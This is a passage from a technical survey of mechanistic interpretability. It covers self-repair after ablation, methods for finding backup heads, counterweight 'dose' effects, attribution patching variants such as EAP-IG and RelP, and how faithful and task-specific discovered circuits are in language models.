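McGrath and colleagues use a formula to separate the two mechanisms. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a component that normally equals $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. In erasure, $f = -x$, so a later component always cancels $x$ and the output is always 0. In self-repair, $f = 0$ while $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise, so the output is always $u$. Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, because $f$ replaces $x$ in self-repair, while in erasure $x$ never affected the output.

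### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI and factual prompts are narrow tests. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, in most cases a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

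For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up, on average, for part of the effect lost when the head was ablated. This self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

One contributor is a step that involves no other head or neuron. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$, and the division enlarges everything that remains. If no later head or MLP block reacts, the change in the logit is

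$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take an invented case in which the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this as a rough figure, because the ratios were so erratic that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100%.

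Individual neurons that erase part of a head's output also contribute to the compensation seen after ablation. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ looks like repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. The final MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet for one head the strongest neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Compensation can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons on any one token and still involve many neurons across all text.

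Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model when it reads general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, and the earlier heads usually act on it first. This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each refine the current prediction, so a later head can do what an earlier one has not. As evidence against it, they note that the model does not appear to compensate for the loss of heads that simply attend to the previous token.

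They are fairly optimistic about circuit research because a few components matter so much more than the rest that losing a fraction of their measured effect would not hide them. This argument does not apply when repair is almost complete, as it is for the three IOI name movers.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a general procedure. The researcher supplies a primary set, meaning components that are already known to matter, and the procedure looks for components that become important once the set is gone. For attention heads it works as follows:

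1. Run the intact model and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate in addition to the primary set and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

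In symbols, the score of head $u$ given the primary set $S$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\bigr),$$

where $z_A$ is the list of logits after ablating the set $A$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. It doesn't require the right answer. The subtraction removes any importance that a head had from the start, so a head with the same large effect in both conditions scores zero.

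Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be insufficient to detect a backup head. Their example is an OR gate in which one member, the backup, is completely dormant. A signal $q$ equals 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed, and the output is $q + (1 - q)a$, where $a$ is the backup's activation. While $q = 1$, changing $a$ does not affect the output and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero, so the backup is indistinguishable from a disconnected head.

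They also prove that the change in the effect of a head $u$ equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. If the set contains $s_1$ and $s_2$, the sum includes the interaction of $u$ with $s_1$, its interaction with $s_2$, and the three-way interaction among them. One extra round of ablations therefore captures interactions of every order, but it doesn't show which member of the set a backup head replaces.

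On the IOI task, the primary set was the three name movers, which left 141 candidate heads. Setting the name movers to zero lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The next table compares ways of ranking the candidates. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

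| Ranking of heads | AUC for the known backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

The AUC makes the top of the list look better than it is. Only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out, since they listed only the eight strongest.

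Two controls support the ranking. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, so the procedure does not merely find heads that react to any disturbance. They also repeated the test with the normalisation factors fixed at their intact-model values. The AUC rose to 0.983, which rules out Rushing and Nanda's normalisation effect as the source of the result.

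Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which favours any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads from measurements of the intact model alone, and the AUC on this list was 0.983. But a simpler score, the correlation between a head's activity and the name movers' activity in the intact model, had an AUC of 0.955 on the second list and 0.93 on the first. Researchers can therefore find these backups from measurements of the intact model if they compare heads with one another instead of scoring each head separately.

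### The gap in the IOI circuit

A backup should affect the behaviour once the primary set is removed. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their intact-model values, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the known backups fixed instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread between trials.

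They then tested whether adding the top-ranked heads makes the circuit more complete. They compared how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the full model and when only the circuit is active. The gap between the two drops would be zero if the circuit contained everything that responds to their removal.

| Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
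| As documented by Wang and colleagues | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads that grew most | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that had the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

The procedure roughly halves the gap and does slightly better than the documented circuit. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal closes more of the gap, but is much worse at finding the known backups. The eight heads it selects also function differently from those backups. Gong and colleagues ablated each set of heads together with the name movers, then compared the output with the result of ablating the name movers and the known backups. The KL divergence was 0.46 for the heads with the largest effects and 0.17 for the heads whose effects grew most. A circuit can therefore match the full model's response on one measure without containing the same components.

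The gap of 0.24 applies only to removing the name movers. The greedy search by Wang and colleagues had found much larger mismatches, mostly with subsets that mixed several types of head. Adding backups for one type of head may leave most of those mismatches in place.

Gong and colleagues also tested the procedure on other models, using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The test covered eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all eight, adding the heads that the procedure selected completed the circuit better than adding random heads. The procedure beat a tougher comparison, adding the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five. That alternative requires no joint ablation, so joint ablation seems to add fairly little if a researcher already knows what role the missing heads play.

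Growth also only weakly predicts how much each head repairs. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of primary set, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

### Counterweights and the dose law

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation can occur without any component switching on. They extend the idea of erasure to explain how. If a neuron always subtracts an amount proportional to an earlier component's signal, weakening the signal automatically weakens the subtraction, so ablation reveals a relationship that was already present in the intact model.

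Complete ablation cannot distinguish this from a switch, because it shows the response at only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They use "the core" to mean the upstream neuron or neurons that they disturb.

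Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

- At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value, as in the intact model.
- At a dose of 0, it takes the midpoint value, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.
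- At a dose of −1, it takes its value from the partner statement, so it favours the opposite answer.

Standard ablations correspond to doses that the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one (invented numbers). The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zero ablation overshoots the opposite answer's signal in the first case and exaggerates the correct signal in the second. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but the dose can vary widely between pairs.

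At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the verdict. They call these parts directions. Some are single neurons, and others are patterns in the weights of a head or MLP block. To measure the contribution of direction $r$, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead over the wrong one fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

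$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$ when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

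A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like self-repair. On true statements its own term is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73. The fitted line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and 0.40 at a dose of −1. Removing the core's signal, which sets the dose to 0, therefore raises the contribution by 0.73. The neuron still pushes against the correct answer, only less than before, but an experimenter might mistake the rise for self-repair.

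Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The weights alone partly predicted the size of a slope. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

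These counts do not show how common counterweights are. Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", and a different selection could give a different ratio. The experiment also covers only one task and one token position.

The straight line is also an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. These predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error on these predictions, relative to the measurement noise. The results are evidence for a smooth response over a sudden switch, but not for a straight line over other smooth curves. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

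### What the core neurons leave unexplained

The core was only one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues measured the correct answer's lead on the true statement and on its false partner, and added the two. In Llama, moving the core from a dose of 1 to −1 lowered this total from 7.78 to 3.67, a fall of 52.7%. In the other three models, the total fell by between 53.9% and 56.6%.

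This is strong evidence of concentration, but it doesn't show that one or two neurons account for half of the lead, because a dose of −1 removes the core's signal and also inserts evidence for the wrong answer. If the lead falls roughly in proportion to the dose, removing the signal alone would reduce it by only about half as much, or 26% to 28%. The core also depends on earlier layers. Llama's core neuron, in layer 18, can separate true statements from false ones only because earlier components supply the information, so one neuron may carry the effects of many causes.

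The models kept 43% to 47% of their lead even when the core favoured the wrong answer, so other components must have outweighed it. Ahmad and colleagues did not identify those components, and the result doesn't show whether the unexplained half of the effect lies in a few more neurons or in thousands. Some directions still carried information about whether the statement was true when the core was at the midpoint, which suggests that there are other routes.

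### Dormant backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the IOI circuit. Their core was two of the three name movers, which left ten of the circuit's heads in later layers. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A head that lowers the logit of the name the model is about to output had the steepest slope, −0.89, while the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what earlier work called backup is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

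Measurements by Gong and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They calculated how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

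About half of the compensation came from heads that are not on the list of backups. These include the two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit, so some of the group's change is probably those two lowering it less, as the counterweight account predicts. But the known backups had no overall lowering effect to lose, because they already raised the correct name's logit in the intact model. After the removal, they raised it more.

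The dose law cannot distinguish a neuron that opposes the answer and then opposes it less from a head that helps a little and then helps more, because both produce a negative slope. They differ in the sign of their contribution in the intact model. The IOI circuit appears to contain both kinds of component.

The counterweight account is more convincing as an objection to the idea of a switch. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The rise was almost exactly proportional to the reduction, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. "Dormant" is therefore a poor description of these heads as a group, because they are weakly active in the intact model and become more active as the name movers weaken.

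The behavior of individual heads is less clear. One backup head in layer 10 tripled its direct contribution, from 0.07 to 0.21, when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head, but they disturbed two name movers instead of three and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution, so the two results need not conflict. The law applies only within the natural range of activations, so it may not describe severe zero ablations, such as those of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

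### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Conditional co-ablation and the dose law both start with components that researchers already think are important. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is needed. The question came from a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all.

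The questions required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and patched the 12 neurons' activations from that run into the run on the full question. A subset flips the answer if the model then gives "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped the answer.

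| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips: median (range) | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

For each of the 28 flipped questions, part of the group was enough to change the answer. For 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

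The neurons' effects mostly added up, unlike those of redundant inputs to an OR gate. Yavuz predicted each subset's effect by summing the effects of its neurons, and the best-fitting slopes were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in the three models, so the subsets' effects were about a fifth smaller than predicted. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the detection threshold. The shortfall seems to come from many small overlaps, although the limited numerical precision would have hidden smaller interactions between pairs.

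Disjoint subsets of neurons can each be enough to flip an answer, even without any interaction, because the answer flips whenever the correct answer's lead falls below zero. Suppose removing each of the 12 neurons lowers that lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, removing any five neurons flips the answer, and the 12 neurons include two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz's results follow this pattern, with disjoint subsets in 13 of 15 questions where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is uncertain. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how confident the model was before any neurons were removed.

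In a separate experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but failed another. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations typically varied by only 0.12 around a value of about 2.5, so they could have carried very little information about any particular city.

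The model relies on these neurons, but they do not help it choose one capital over another. In the two-step questions, by contrast, activations from unrelated questions lowered the lead by between 85% and 92%. Those neurons do carry information about the question, but much of the effect of patching them comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

The near-additivity may also be partly due to how Yavuz chose the neurons. Half of each group had the largest measured effects when patched alone, and the other half had the next-largest effects as estimated from gradients. Both criteria favour neurons that act independently and tend to exclude neurons that matter only when others are missing. Testing every subset of a group also cannot reveal interactions with neurons outside it.

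## How much of a behaviour do discovered circuits explain?

Researchers can test every subset of 12 neurons, but a whole network has too many subsets to test them all. Instead, they usually find a circuit by giving each component or connection an approximate score and keeping those that score highest. How much of the behaviour the circuit explains depends on how good the scores are, how large the circuit is, and what the experimenter replaces everything outside it with.

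### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs one run per connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections even if we count only attention heads and MLP blocks as components, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. The forward runs record each component's activation on the original prompt, $a_c$, and on the altered prompt, $a_c'$. The backward pass calculates the gradient of the outcome measure $m$, which is the rate at which $m$ would change if an activation changed slightly. The estimated effect of patching component $c$ is

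$$\hat{e}_c = (a_c' - a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}.$$

Apart from its sign, this is the formula Han and colleagues used to select neurons. The version for connections is called edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so one gradient at that input scores every connection into the component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these methods need an altered prompt that lines up with the original, which makes them hard to apply to free-form text.

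### Saturated responses and integrated gradients

The formula assumes that $m$ changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Suppose $m = \min(a, 1)$, and the activation $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. At $a = 3$, $m$ is saturated and its gradient is zero, so the estimate is $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$. The formula can also overestimate an effect. If $a$ is 0.5 on the original prompt and 3 on the altered one, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2.5, although $m$ rises by only 0.5.

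Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the inputs of a network, averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. In the first case, the gradient is 1 for the third of the path where $a$ is below 1, and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which is the true effect. Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and altered prompts, the score with $n$ steps is

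$$\hat{e}_c^{\,IG} = (a_c' - a_c)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{n}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial a_c}.$$

They use five steps, so the average is approximate. In the example, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 only at the first point, which gives an estimate of −0.6.

Averaging gradients along the path also changes how EAP-IG scores redundant components. In the two-head transformer from the theory section, each head scores zero under both single ablation and the plain gradient. If both heads rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so EAP-IG credits each head with half of the output, which is its Shapley value. In this case, EAP-IG estimates the effects of single ablations less accurately than EAP does, but it better identifies what causes the output.

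Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, mostly with circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task. The gap was widest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they left out the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block. On IOI, measured by logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On the task of naming a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence eventually found a fully faithful circuit, but exact patching did not. Exact patching does not guarantee the best circuit because it still scores connections by changing one at a time.

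### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still needs two forward runs and one backward pass, but it replaces the gradient. It changes the rules of the backward pass to treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the normalisation scale. For a neuron's nonlinear function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. In the first example above, the ratio at $a = 3$ is 1/3, so the score is −1, which is exactly right in this case because the altered activation is zero.

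On 100 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching's scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Close agreement with exact patching is a useful check on an approximation, but an approximation that agrees closely will also miss what exact patching misses, such as the members of an OR gate.

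### Predicting joint ablations with a linear model

A list of scores is also a prediction about joint ablation if one assumes that effects add up. The assumption may fail, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes of its own head scores, because the final normalisation and later components can respond nonlinearly. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turned the assumption into something they could test. For each input, their method works as follows:

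1. Choose a random subset of components, zero them together, and record the output.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times.
3. Fit a linear model that gives each component a fixed score and predicts the output from the scores of the components left intact.
4. Ablate new random subsets and compare the outputs with the model's predictions.

The predictions would be perfect if the components' effects added up and there were enough data to estimate the scores. Shah and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers. In a network with 2,306 convolutional filters, they ablated 10% of the filters at a time, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the true outputs. The correlation fell only to 0.68 when the new subsets contained 15% of the filters. In a larger network with 22,720 filters, they ablated 5% at a time, and the correlation was 0.65. Scores from ablating each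 filter alone predicted the same outputs with a correlation of only 0.34, so a filter's effect in an intact network poorly predicts its effect when about 1,100 others are missing.

A correlation of 0.65 means the linear model explains about 42% of the variance. Some of the rest is probably sampling error rather than interaction between components, because the larger network's 22,720 scores were estimated from only 100,000 ablated subsets.

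The scores also depend on how many components the experimenter ablates at once. Suppose each component in the invented 22-component network has a 10% chance of being ablated. Ablating $A$ matters only when $B$ is also missing, which happens 10% of the time, so $A$ scores 0.1. If the chance is 50%, $A$ scores 0.5, which is its Shapley value. Each minor component scores 0.05 in both cases. At 10%, the best linear model's predictions have a correlation of 0.66 with the true output, although the network contains just one interaction. A correlation of this size can therefore come from many small interactions or from a single strong one.

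The scores were good enough to find some effects that depended on very few filters. Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. Shah and colleagues trained another network after adding a blue square to half of the training images of aeroplanes. Adding the square to other images then lowered accuracy to 37%, and zeroing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, restored it to 84%.

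They report that the linear model also predicts ablations in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2. Later evidence on additivity in language models is mixed. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons were close to additive, but ablating the name movers and backups in the IOI circuit together did nearly twice as much damage as ablating them separately. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits one model with interaction terms and one without to the same 5,000 random ablations of 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, then uses each model to choose which heads to keep.

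### Scoring circuits across sizes

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares search methods by how closely their circuits match the full network at ten circuit sizes. Its score, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line $f = 1$, so 0 is a perfect match at every size. The table gives scores for some of the methods, and its last column is for a difficult set of school science questions.

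| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG had the best average across the benchmark. Scoring whole components did much worse than scoring connections, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, which makes small circuits impossible. Exact patching did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples, since the method is slow, and because the effects of individual connections may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

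They also trained a small transformer to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check each method's ranking against it. The AUC was 0.71 for EAP-IG and 0.81 for a slower variant that averages along a path between activations. Exact patching had an AUC of 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A method can get a distance near zero even if its small circuits explain little of the behaviour. The distance gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half of it comes from circuits with more than half of the network's connections. If a method's circuits recovered none of the behaviour with up to 1% of the connections and all of it with 2% or more, its distance would be only about 0.01. EAP-IG can therefore get a distance of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small even though Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits, with up to 3% of the connections, recovered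 only about 60% of the logit difference. Random scores give a distance of about 0.75, the value for circuits that recover nothing even with half of the connections.

These scores date from the benchmark's release in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in a competition later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains over the original methods from ensembles, which combine several sets of scores, and from regularisation, which discourages a method from fitting noise.

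### Recurrence across examples and specificity to a task

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test without being a good description of how a model does a task. It might be an average of circuits that differ between examples, or contain components that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a difficult set of science questions.

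For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored the components with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They then measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.
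- **Necessity** is the accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit, minus the accuracy lost by zeroing a random set with the same number and types of components, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is zeroed.

| | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
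|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to their task. For circuits found with EAP-IG, zeroing the IOI circuit damages addition about as much as zeroing the addition circuit does. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, so it is not a by-product of zeroing activations.

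The first result follows partly from the size of the lists. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% is a list of 24, and EAP-IG filled these lists almost entirely with the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two lists of 24 drawn only from those 26 blocks share at least 22, so high reuse and low specificity are almost unavoidable, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks. Zeroing so many blocks probably causes the kind of general damage seen with the critical neurons in larger models.

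Li and Subramani found some components that were mostly specific to addition. When they zeroed only the heads and blocks that addition did not share with another task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, zeroing the unshared components hurt accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The low reuse of neurons is partly due to the cut-off, which keeps the top 10% of neurons, about 23,000 to 35,000 for each example. Many of these neurons presumably have tiny scores, and small differences between prompts could move them on or off the list. But reuse was also low with shorter lists. The few neurons that do recur have a large effect on accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit of these neurons had 2,242 neurons, just under 1% of the total. Across the five models, zeroing such circuits removed about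 half of the normal accuracy, on top of the loss from zeroing random neurons.

IOI is an exception, because zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. If so, a circuit built only from recurring components leaves out the ones that determine the answer.

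### Disagreement between search methods

EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to estimate the effects of patching, but they produced very different circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task and model, the average overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

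The direction of patching may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's scores on the altered prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts. Denoising and noising find different members of AND and OR gates, so two accurate methods could produce different lists. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks also differed greatly in necessity.

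Overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared their circuit for naming a word's category with their circuit for matching a capital to its country. The circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. A few important connections, such as the one into the first MLP block, can matter more than the total number shared.

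### A circuit for in-context learning

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured coverage, which tests of necessity and specificity do not. They used two controls: a random set of heads and no heads at all. The model's task is to label sentences by example. A prompt might have several complaints followed by "bar" and several compliments followed by "foo", then a new complaint, which the model should label "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn their meaning from the prompt. The outcome measure, which they call the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

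In one account of Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress whichever label came last.

The effect is widely spread across these heads. Ablating the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats, but ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. When Gao and Gao changed the class of an example sentence or the query so that the other label became correct, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the output and 46 for 80%.

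Seventeen of the twenty readers seem to carry information that the other three lack. Gao and Gao ablated the 17 and multiplied the output of the other three to test whether there are so many readers because each one's output is too weak. On prompts with rare-word labels, ablating the 17 lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced that drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse.

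### Keeping only the named heads

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads. For the coverage test, Gao and Gao kept a set of named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They first named 67 heads, then added 12 after ablating the others one by one. They added another 110 after a later search on prompts where the labels were ordinary words. The next table shows the margin when the replacement values come from another prompt with the same pair of labels.

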